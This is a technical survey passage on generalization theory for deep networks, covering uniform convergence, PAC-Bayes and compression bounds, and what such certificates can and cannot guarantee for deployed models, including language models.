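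The networks also fitted images made of random noise, and a larger Inception network fitted 95% of a million random labels on ImageNet. Regularization explains little of the difference between the two runs, since adding it raised test accuracy on true labels only from 86% to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it does not help to assume that training can reach only a simple subset of the class. A simple subset could not have fitted the random labels, so the high risk would have appeared as training errors.

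### Uniform convergence over the models that training finds

Training on real images may still lead only to a small set of well-behaved models, even if training on random labels leads to others. Theorists therefore derived bounds from properties of the trained weights, such as how far they moved from their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) began *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* by checking how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. With more data, the test error fell, but the bounds rose roughly as n^0.68, where n is the number of training examples, because the weights moved further from their starting values. The bounds behaved better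 when each step used more examples.

They then constructed a problem in which no choice of hypothesis class can help. Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. D is much larger than n.

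The learner is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. After one gradient step for each example, its signal weights are 2nu, and its noise weights are the sum of the noise parts of all the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The classifier adds up the weighted input and answers with the sign of the total. Three cases show what happens for an input whose label is +1:

- On a new input, the signal contributes +4. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the weights and contributes close to 0, so the answer is right.
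- On a training example, the signal contributes +4 and the example's own noise, which is part of the weights, contributes about +32. The answer is right again.
- On a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the signal contributes +4 and the noise about −32, so the answer is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example produces a second data set. The classifier gets every example in this data set wrong, although its risk is close to zero. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the second data set is as probable as the first.

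Such pairs make uniform convergence bounds useless. A bound may exclude a set of unlucky samples with total probability δ. On every remaining sample, it must cover the gap between risk and empirical risk for every classifier in the class. Excluding one member of each pair would remove half the total probability, so for δ up to 1/4 some sample and its reversal both remain. The classifier learned from the first has a risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the second, so the bound must be nearly 1. This happens even when the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have negligible risk.

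*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this example does not contradict the equivalence between uniform convergence and learnability. That equivalence is about success on every distribution, and the example involves only one algorithm on one distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network that they trained with SGD to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified the moved points even when the training set had about 60,000 points, though its error on random test points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training points.

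Nagarajan and Kolter's result has two limits. They trained their models without regularization, and uniform convergence may still work with it. Their argument also concerns bounds on the gap between error on a sample and error in use in both directions, while a safety certificate only needs to limit how much worse a model does in use. But they note that existing techniques bound both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a probability distribution over models and look one-sided, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

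### Bounding a nearby model instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do most of the work if we apply it to a surrogate, a model that behaves much like the learned one. The learned model's expected gap between risk and empirical risk is the sum of three terms:

- the learned model's risk minus the surrogate's risk
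- the surrogate's risk minus its empirical risk
- the surrogate's empirical risk minus the learned model's empirical risk.

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term.

In one of their examples, the inputs are random strings of bits, and the label depends on whether ones or zeros are more common. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 10,000 training strings of 100 bits, its risk is negligible, but it is wrong on every string in a sample made of those flipped strings, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate discards the first 30 bits of each training string and redraws them at random for every new input. Its risk is the same on average, but its errors are spread over so many strings that it makes few on any sample. The theorem then bounds the learned classifier's expected gap at about 0.013%.

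This explains why the classifier generalizes, but it does not give a developer a certificate, because the bound is an average over training sets and someone has to find a suitable surrogate. In another example, on linear regression, the surrogate is the model that training would have produced from labels without noise, which a developer does not have.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, made a related idea practical. They train a simpler model that has a good bound, then measure how often it disagrees with the target network on fresh inputs. The network can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or where the two disagree, so its risk is at most the sum of the two rates. The fresh inputs need no labels, so they are easier to collect than a labeled test set. They tested the method on image classifiers and on two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The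 simpler model's bound comes from PAC-Bayes or from compression (how few training examples or bits are enough to describe a model), because VC bounds for deep networks are vacuous or too hard to compute.

### Testing measures of complexity

Even a vacuous bound might be useful if it were lower for networks that generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures, many taken from bounds, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Their main experiment varied seven training and design choices, with three options for each, which gave 2,187 networks. They aimed to stop training every network at the same loss, then used rank correlation to compare each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalization gap. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and −1 means the order is reversed.

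The VC dimension scored −0.25 and the number of parameters −0.18. A bound based on the spectral norms of the layers, which limit how much each layer can stretch its input, scored −0.54. An auditor who compared two of these networks and chose the one with the lower spectral bound would have picked the one with the larger generalization gap about three times out of four. Among the main measures, sharpness scored best, at 0.48. It measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error.

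Later studies found that even the better measures are unreliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained an image classifier and changed only the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. On small training sets, the path norm, one of the better measures in the earlier study, fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for three data sets of very different difficulty.

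Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no formula that uses only the model and the training set can be accurate in every case. Suppose a class shatters d equally likely inputs, and a model from that class perfectly fits a training set containing half of them. If the model is also right about all the other inputs, its risk is 0. If the other inputs have random labels, it gets about half of them wrong, so its risk is about 1/4. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

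Including the training algorithm in the formula does not solve the problem. Gastpar and colleagues show that, for sufficiently rich classes, no formula can estimate an algorithm's risk accurately on all distributions if the algorithm learns certain targets well. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound name the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. Their theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network, or apply to held-out tests, which use additional data.

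### What older theory already explained

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much of the mystery comes from relying on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which penalise every model for the size of the whole class. A simple extension of the finite-class bound avoids this. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each model h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

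risk ≤ empirical risk + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With equal weights, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, and the penalty is as large as before. If the weights favour models with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the number of bits in the compressed model times ln 2. A billion-parameter network can then have a useful bound if it compresses to a small enough file.

This bound can differ between the two CIFAR-10 networks. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories must contain about 166,000 bits of information. Compression cannot shrink it below that size except by an extraordinary coincidence, so its bound is at least 107%. True labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may compress much further.

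Wilson also shows that much simpler models behave the same way. A polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on higher powers, can fit pure noise perfectly, yet it still fits simple data with a simple curve. The same account covers double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. Researchers had described this pattern by 1989.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorems because the weighted bound is valid for every distribution but small only for those where training produces a compressible network that fits the data. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly. The bound often covers a compressed version of the network instead of the original. That is a drawback for a theorist who wants to explain the original, but a company can deploy the compressed version.

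### What a vacuous bound means for safety

A vacuous bound, such as a proof that a network's risk is at most 100%, is true but gives no information about the network. A developer cannot use it as a safety certificate, and it does not show that the network is dangerous. Any bound based on the hypothesis class alone is the same for the CIFAR-10 network with a risk of 14% as for the one with a risk of 90%, so a regulator could not use it to tell them apart.

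A test set can still provide strong evidence about the same network. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If nobody had used them to choose the model, the test-set bound would put the risk of the network trained on true labels at no more than about 14.8% on images from the same distribution, with 95% confidence.

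## PAC-Bayes bounds and the first useful certificates for deep networks

The weighted bound in the previous section adds a penalty that depends on ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight the developer gave model h in advance. This works for a countable list of models. But a network's parameters are real numbers, and a continuous distribution gives every exact setting of them probability zero, so the penalty is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a region of similar networks instead of a single one. David McAllester proved early versions in the late 1990s. In 2017, PAC-Bayes bounds led to the first non-vacuous certificates for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

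### Priors, posteriors and randomized predictors

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two probability distributions over models, a prior P and a posterior Q. The developer fixes P without using the data that will certify the model, but may use those data to choose Q in any way. The bound applies to a randomized predictor, or Gibbs predictor, which draws a new model from Q for every input and gives that model's answer. The risk of Q is the average risk of the models drawn from it, and its empirical risk is their average empirical risk on the certification data.

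The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but neither distribution has to express a belief. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) explains that the prior is only a reference point and that the posterior does not have to follow from it by Bayes' rule. A badly chosen prior can lead to a wrong conclusion in Bayesian inference, but it only loosens a PAC-Bayes bound, which still holds.

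The penalty for choosing Q depends on its KL divergence from P:

KL(Q||P) = the average of ln( q(w) / p(w) ) over models w drawn from Q,

where q and p are the two probability densities. It is zero if Q equals P. If Q is the prior restricted to a region that holds a millionth of its probability, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. If Q is a single model from a countable list, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the weighted bound. The penalty is therefore small when training finds a large region of good networks close to where the prior puts its probability.

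### The theorem and its proof

McAllester's bound, with constants that later authors improved, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

risk(Q) ≤ empirical risk(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a tighter form in 2001, and Andreas Maurer sharpened it in 2004:

kl( empirical risk(Q) || risk(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Lowercase kl is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities a and b of heads, kl(a||b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). If the empirical risk is zero, the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, because kl(0||b) is close to b for small b. The finite-class bounds in the first section have the same difference in rate.

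*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) sets out the full proof, which begins with a single model that the developer fixed before seeing the sample. The model's empirical risk is probably close to its risk, and Maurer showed that the average of e^(n·kl(empirical risk || risk)) over possible samples is at most 2√n. Because the developer also fixed the prior P in advance, the same limit applies if we average over models drawn from P as well. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So the exponential's average over P, for the sample actually drawn, is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

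The next step, called a change of measure, moves from P to Q. For any function φ of the model and any Q,

average of φ over Q ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln( average of e^φ over P ).

Setting φ to n·kl(empirical risk || risk) makes the right-hand side at most KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ). Since kl is convex, the kl between two averages is no greater than the average kl, and dividing by n gives the theorem. An unlucky sample can break only the bound on the average over P, because the change of measure holds for every Q. The developer can therefore search for the Q with the lowest bound without adding a correction for the search.

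### The first certificates for overparametrized networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the theorem in this way. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They suspected that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds solutions surrounded by many others that are nearly as good, which would allow a broad posterior and a small KL divergence.

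Their posterior adds independent Gaussian noise to each weight, with a separate noise level for each. The prior is also Gaussian, with one noise level for all weights. They centred it on the random initial weights, which is legitimate because those weights do not depend on the data. Starting with the posterior centred on the trained weights, they ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the centre and the noise levels together. More noise brings the posterior closer to the prior but makes the network less accurate, and the optimization balances these effects. Because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, they trained on a smooth substitute, then used the kl form to compute the final certificate for the 0-1 loss. The empirical risk of Q cannot be computed exactly, so they estimated it from 150,000 random draws of the weights and allowed for the sampling error.

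For a network with 471,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144 and the empirical risk of the randomized predictor was 2.8%. With n = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, the right-hand side of the kl bound is

(5,144 + 9.8) / 55,000 = 0.0937.

The certificate is the largest p for which kl(0.028||p) is at most 0.0937. Solving numerically gives p = 0.161, so the risk is at most 16.1%. Dziugaite and Roy reported the same figure, after small corrections for choosing the prior's noise level and for the random draws. McAllester's form would give 24.4%.

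The randomized predictor's test error was 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. Across the six networks trained on true labels, the certificates ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while bounds from held-out images were around 3%. The certificates were therefore loose, but they were far below the 50% error rate of guessing, even though the best known upper bound on the smallest network VC dimension was 26 million. A KL divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits, whereas storing the network's weights at 32 bits each takes about 15 million bits.

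Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network of the same size on random labels. Its KL divergence was 201,131 and its bound was vacuous, as it had to be for a predictor with a risk of 50%. PAC-Bayes bounds can thus distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that no bound based on the hypothesis class alone can do.

### Training the prior on part of the data

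The KL divergence accounts for most of the value of these bounds. Keeping it small requires a prior close to where training ends up, and random starting weights are a poor guide to that. But the theorem requires the prior to be independent only of the data used to certify the model, so a developer can split the training set, train the prior on one part, and compute the bound on the remaining m examples. The posterior may use all the data. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the resulting bound, which is the kl form with m in place of n and the empirical risk measured on those m examples only. The bound remains valid because the theorem applies to the second part of the data with the first part held fixed, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains.

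A trained prior can give a tighter bound than the best prior that uses no data. In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) adapted Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose weights accumulate noise from every training example. In their version, the learning steps shrink over time, so the earliest examples contribute most of the noise. With 100 examples, the PAC-Bayes bound they studied was vacuous on average for every prior fixed in advance, even one designed with knowledge of the true distribution. A prior that used the first 24 examples lowered the bound to about 15%.

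Another method avoids splitting the data. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, Dziugaite and Roy (2018) trained the prior with an algorithm that limits how much any single example can affect the result, and proved a somewhat looser bound that allows using the same data twice. On the full ten-digit MNIST task, their best certificate was 21%, for a predictor with 12% test error.

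Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained much lower figures on MNIST by splitting the data. They also trained the posterior on bounds that are tighter when the error is small. The table compares their results with those of Dziugaite and Roy.

| Task and source | Prior | Test error of randomized predictor | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy | Random starting weights | 3.4% | 16.1% |
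| MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Random starting weights | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Trained on 50% of the data | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Trained on 50% of the data | 16.86% | 19.54% |
| CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Trained on 70% of the data | 14.75% | 16.67% |

The CIFAR-10 network had 15 layers and about 13 million parameters. These certificates are close enough to the test errors to help someone decide whether to deploy the predictor.

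### Is this just a held-out test?

In the MNIST experiments, training the prior reduced the KL divergence per example from 0.1039 to 0.0001. The posterior hardly moved from the prior, and its test error was 1.04%, the same as for the network at the centre of the prior. On CIFAR-10, further training on all the data lowered the test error only from 14.90% to 14.75%. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, conclude that on harder tasks like CIFAR-10 this method amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data, with PAC-Bayes as an added complication.

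An ordinary test would also have given a better error bound. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 15,000 images remained after training the prior. If the prior's central network had misclassified 14.9% of them, the test-set bound would have been about 15.4%, compared with the PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.67%.

Foong and colleagues explain part of this difference. If the posterior equals the prior, the kl bound becomes the Chernoff bound, a standard approximation to the test-set bound, with an extra term of ln(2√n)/n. Whether that term is necessary has been an open question since 2002. Even without it, the Chernoff bound is looser than exact binomial inversion, and they prove that no bound from the usual PAC-Bayes proof can match exact inversion in this case. With no errors on 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the kl bound is 0.083% when the posterior equals the prior, while the test-set bound is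 0.03%.

García-Pérez and colleagues also computed their own certificates without a trained prior. They derived tighter approximations to the kl bound and a way to run gradient descent on its exact value. They also corrected for the mismatch between the 0-1 loss and the smooth loss used in training. On MNIST, this lowered their certificate from 42.5% to 31.5%, about the same as the 31.55% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for the same network design. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 90%, their best certificate was 73.8%, for a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters. With larger networks, the KL penalty tended to keep the posterior so close to the random prior that the network learned little or nothing.

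*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) tries to remove this dependence on size by working in data space instead of weight space. Its certificate for an MNIST network with 4.2 million parameters is 8.8%, compared with 947% from a classical weight-space bound. The network's test error is 0.82%, so a held-out test would still be far more informative.

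There are two main arguments for PAC-Bayes despite this. One is that labelled data may be scarce. Foong and colleagues studied simple classification tasks with only 30 examples each, and optimized both the learning method and the bound over 80,000 such tasks. The best guarantee came from learning on 12 examples and testing on 18. But the resulting model had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictor with the same split, because the PAC-Bayes predictor learned from all 30. A developer with so little data may have to choose between a better model and a better certificate for a worse one, whereas a developer with 60,000 images can set some aside with little effect on the model.

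The other argument is that a test set can show that a network generalizes but not why. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues mainly want that explanation, and a bound based on the size of a region of good networks is at least a possible one. García-Pérez and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes in its present form can explain the success of deep learning, because the penalty grows with the number of parameters even when the network effectively uses only a few. The dispute matters little for a safety certificate, since a regulator can rely on a sound test without knowing why the network passed it.

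PAC-Bayes certificates can also help choose between models. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of an MNIST network with different settings and found that versions with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. They could therefore choose settings without a separate validation set. A union bound over the settings keeps the certificate valid after this choice, and they calculate that even 42 million combinations would barely change the certificates.

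### Certificates for reinforcement-learning agents

Data are often scarce in robotics because each trial takes time and may damage the machine. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies PAC-Bayes to actor-critic agents, which learn by trial and error, using one network (the actor) to choose actions and another (the critic) to estimate future reward. The researchers trained agents to control five simulated walking robots, froze each agent's policy, and ran it for 100 episodes to collect data for the certificate. They used another 100 episodes as a test.

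Researchers divided the certifying data into up to six parts and trained a sequence of predictors, using the posterior from each stage as the prior for the next. At each stage they bounded only how much the new predictor's loss exceeded a scaled-down version of the previous one's loss. This difference varies less than the loss itself, so bounding it takes less data. On one robot, six stages gave certificates about as tight as those from simpler methods with twice as much data. For well-trained policies, the certificates were also closely correlated with the test errors.

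The certificate, however, limits the average squared error of the predictors' estimates of the agent's return, which is its total reward with later rewards counting for less. It does not limit how often the robot falls over or causes damage. An agent that reliably falls after two steps could have an excellent certificate, because its return is easy to predict. The theorem also assumes independent examples, but successive moments in an episode are strongly correlated. Tasdighi and colleagues thinned the data to reduce the correlation, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. To certify a frozen policy's failure rate, a developer could instead count the failures in independent episodes and use the test-set bound. By the rule of three, 100 episodes without a failure would give a bound of about 3%.

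### From a randomized predictor to the network in use

The certificates in the table apply to predictors that draw new weights for every input, but most developers deploy one fixed network. The network at the centre of the posterior is usually more accurate than the randomized predictor. In the MNIST experiment with random starting weights, it misclassified 2.57% of test images, while the randomized predictor misclassified 5.13%. But the theorem gives no guarantee for that network, because the average error of many networks is little evidence of the error of any one of them.

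A developer could deploy the randomized predictor itself, but its inconsistency may be a weakness. Suppose a randomized safety filter misses a particular unsafe output 3% of the time. A user who resubmits that output 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting it past the filter at least once, whereas a fixed filter would give the same answer every time.

If the developer draws one network from the posterior and keeps it, Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee. With a certificate of 1.55%, the chance of drawing a network with a risk of 15.5% or more is at most one in ten. The developer could instead use a majority vote over the whole posterior. The vote can be wrong on an input only if at least half of the posterior is wrong, so its risk is at most twice that of the randomized predictor, which gives a bound of 3.1%. Derandomized bounds, which García-Pérez and colleagues mention as a separate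 line of work, apply directly to a single network drawn from the posterior.

To certify the trained network itself, theorists have tried to show that small noise in its weights barely changes its outputs. The posterior must then be very narrow, which makes the KL divergence in the bound large. For Gaussians with the same noise level σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², so reducing σ tenfold multiplies the divergence by 100. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues report that most attempts to transfer non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds to the underlying network fail for this reason. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) describes a different approach by Than and Phan, who in 2025 obtained non-vacuous bounds for unmodified trained networks by partitioning the data in advance.

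A developer who already has a certified randomized predictor can also bound the risk of a fixed network, using the disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues from the previous section. If the predictor's certified risk is at most 1.55%, and a test on fresh unlabelled inputs bounds its rate of disagreement with the fixed network at 1%, the fixed network's risk is at most 2.55%, provided both bounds hold. With fresh labelled inputs, the developer can test the fixed network directly.

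## Compression bounds, from small subsets of data to language models

Compression bounds are small when a short message can reproduce the trained model. The message can be a few training examples or a computer file. Either way, the bound applies to a single fixed model, whereas most of the certificates in the previous section apply to a predictor that draws new weights for every input. The first non-vacuous bounds for large language models were also compression bounds.

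### Models that a few examples determine

Suppose the company's filter gives each output two scores, one for violence and one for fraud, and passes an output only if the point with those coordinates lies inside a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The learning algorithm chooses the smallest rectangle that contains every safe output in a sample of 10,000, and in this case the rectangle excludes every unsafe one. At most four outputs determine the rectangle, one on each side. Someone who received only those outputs could draw the same rectangle and use it to label the rest of the sample correctly.

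Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1986 why such a model generalizes. Fix four positions in the sample in advance, say the 3rd, 17th, 204th and 9,000th outputs. The rectangle around those four does not depend on the other 9,996, so the others serve as a held-out test for it. The algorithm chose its four outputs after seeing the data, but there are only about 4.2 × 10^14 ways to choose up to four outputs from 10,000, and the union bound can cover them all. If the rectangle labels all the remaining outputs correctly, its risk is at most

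ε = ( ln(number of possible choices) + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − k),

where k is the number of retained examples. With δ = 0.05 this gives (33.7 + 3.0) / 9,996, or 0.37%. The class of such rectangles has VC dimension 4, and the VC bound from the first section gives 1.2% for the same data.

In a general sample compression scheme, the message may also include a short string of bits, each of which adds ln 2 to the numerator. Four examples can specify any of infinitely many rectangles, whereas a bit string of fixed length can specify only finitely many models.

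Several standard algorithms produce models of this kind. A support vector machine depends only on the examples nearest its boundary. The perceptron changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. If all inputs have length 1 and some boundary separates the two groups with a margin of 0.1 on each side, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many dimensions the inputs have. Neural networks usually depend on all their training data, but Pick-To-Learn trains a network on a small, growing subset until it also handles the remaining examples well. Bazinet and colleagues list it as one way to obtain a certified surrogate for their disagreement bound. If 500 of 50,000 examples determine a network, and it classifies all the others correctly, the bound on its error rate is about 5.7%.

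### The sample compression conjecture

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether the converse holds, that is, whether every class with a finite VC dimension d, which is therefore learnable, has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a constant multiple of d examples is always enough.

Researchers found schemes of that size for many particular classes, including half-spaces. For arbitrary classes, the best schemes kept on the order of d log n examples, which grows with the sample size n. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff removed the dependence on n, but the size of their scheme was exponential in d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits are enough. If we ignore constants, this reduces the number of examples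 for d = 20 from about a million to about 7,500. Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates many agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the result autonomously.

The scheme rebuilds the model as a weighted vote among members of H, so the message has to specify which members vote and with what weights. A set of unlabelled examples divides H into cells of models that give those examples the same labels. The recipient takes the first model in each cell, under an ordering both sides fixed in advance, and finds the weights by running a standard algorithm on about d log d labelled examples.

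The hard part is finding a small set of unlabelled examples whose cells contain good enough voters. Cai and colleagues add about d log d examples per round. Each round raises the entropy of the division, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the cells, by at least a fixed amount. The Sauer-Shelah lemma limits the number of cells, and therefore the entropy, so the process must stop after about d log d rounds. The total is then about d² log² d examples.

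A vote among members of H may not match any single member. Chernikov (2026) proved in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that every VC class also has a compression scheme that always returns a member of the class, though the scheme's size is exponential in d. Chernikov cites the near-quadratic result and lists Floyd and Warmuth's linear conjecture as still open.

None of this lowers the number of examples that a developer needs, because Hanneke had already found the optimal order by other means. The theorem also limits only the size of the message, and finding the message may take an impractical amount of computation. The theorem matters because it establishes a general fact about learning, that whenever a class is learnable from data, we can summarise a sample of any size with a moderate number of its own examples.

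### Turning file size into a bound

A developer can also measure a model in bits. In the weighted bound from the section on classical bounds, a model with weight P(h) costs ln(1/P(h)), and the weights may add up to at most 1. Now suppose that, before seeing the data, the developer fixes a file format in which no valid file is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a basic result in information theory, guarantees that the weights 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, where the length is in bits. The penalty is the length times ln 2, and the kl bound from the previous section becomes

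kl( empirical risk || risk ) ≤ ( length × ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The developer can meet the condition on the format with few extra bits by writing the length of each file in front of it. With an efficient code, this adds 11 bits to an 80-bit file and 31 bits to a one-megabyte file.

The bound depends mainly on the number of bits per example. For a yes-or-no classifier that makes no errors on the sample, a file with one bit per example gives an error bound of just over 50%, no better than tossing a coin. This is expected, because a file of that size could simply list the labels. With a tenth of a bit per example, the bound falls to about 7%.

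The file needs to contain only what depends on the certifying examples. The software that reads the file doesn't count toward its size, and neither does any pretrained model, even one with billions of parameters, provided that those examples did not influence the model. So a developer who adapts an existing model has to count only the changes.

Researchers first applied this idea to image classifiers, in work that Bazinet and colleagues summarise. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues connected a network's description length to how well its layers tolerate small perturbations. A year later Wenda Zhou and colleagues used code length to get non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on ImageNet. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues tightened these bounds in 2022. They trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed map expanded into changes to all the weights, and then rounded those numbers to a few levels.

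### Bounds for pretraining language models

The usual loss for a language model is the number of bits it needs to encode the next token. The bounds above require a loss with an upper limit, but this one has none, because a model may give the correct token a probability close to zero. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They treated documents as the independent examples, since neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

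To keep the file small, they combined their earlier method with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and learns a compact correction to each. This gave a non-vacuous bound on the average number of bits per token in new documents. But the compression made the model considerably worse, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*.

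A training set has far more tokens than documents, so Lotfi and colleagues next derived a bound that counts each token as a data point. Tokens depend on one another, so the bound considers each token given the text before it. Counting tokens allowed much larger files and led to non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers fresh draws of the next token after contexts already in the training text, rather than new documents as the earlier bound did.

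In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues studied how a related bound on the generalization gap changes as models grow. The bound depends on the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss, and the error from rounding the weights. When developers divide a growing computing budget optimally between model size and data, the number of parameters per token stays roughly constant, while the variance and the rounding error fall. The bound therefore gets tighter with scale, unlike a VC bound, which gets looser as parameters are added.

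These results help explain why language models generalize. They have little direct bearing on safety, because a low average number of bits per token is compatible with any rate of harmful answers. A safety claim needs a loss that counts harmful answers, or harmful answers that go undetected.

### Prompts, internal features and verifiable tasks

Developers often adapt a language model by changing its prompt rather than its weights. The prompt is then the hypothesis, and the prior can be the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues used this idea to bound the error of prompts for classifying ImageNet pictures, often to within a few percentage points of the test error.

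That work relied on plentiful data. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried a hate-speech task with at most 160 labelled examples. They improved the prior by conditioning the language model on a sentence describing the task, which made suitable prompts more probable. They then ran an automated search for a prompt that minimised the bound, and it found "Is this hate speech?". This prompt takes about 25 bits to encode under the improved prior. Its error was 13.1% on the training data and 11.2% on test data, and the bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence.

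A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt, which takes about 120 bits to encode. That prompt had a lower training error, 8.7%, but a higher test error, 14.1%. Its bound was 95% even when Madras and colleagues recalculated it as if from all 160 examples, so the penalty for length favoured the better prompt. But the 46.8% bound certifies an error rate barely below that of guessing. A prompt that someone writes without looking at the data needs no penalty. If it misclassified 20% of 160 examples, the test-set bound would be about 25% at the same confidence.

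Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the complexity of a model's internal activity instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a model's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty grows with the number of ways to choose the pool of features in use. They evaluated two models on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens:

- For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for random guessing. The measured loss was 6.4 bits when the model ran on the approximated activations.
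- For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.8 bits, compared with 15.6 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.4.

Because both models were fixed before the evaluation, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss of either one. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this bound would be tighter than theirs, but defend their method as an explanation of why the models generalize. That explanation is open to doubt because nearly half of each of their bounds comes from an unnecessary penalty for the choice of pools. They chose the pools using separate calibration data, so the evaluation data could support a bound without the penalty.

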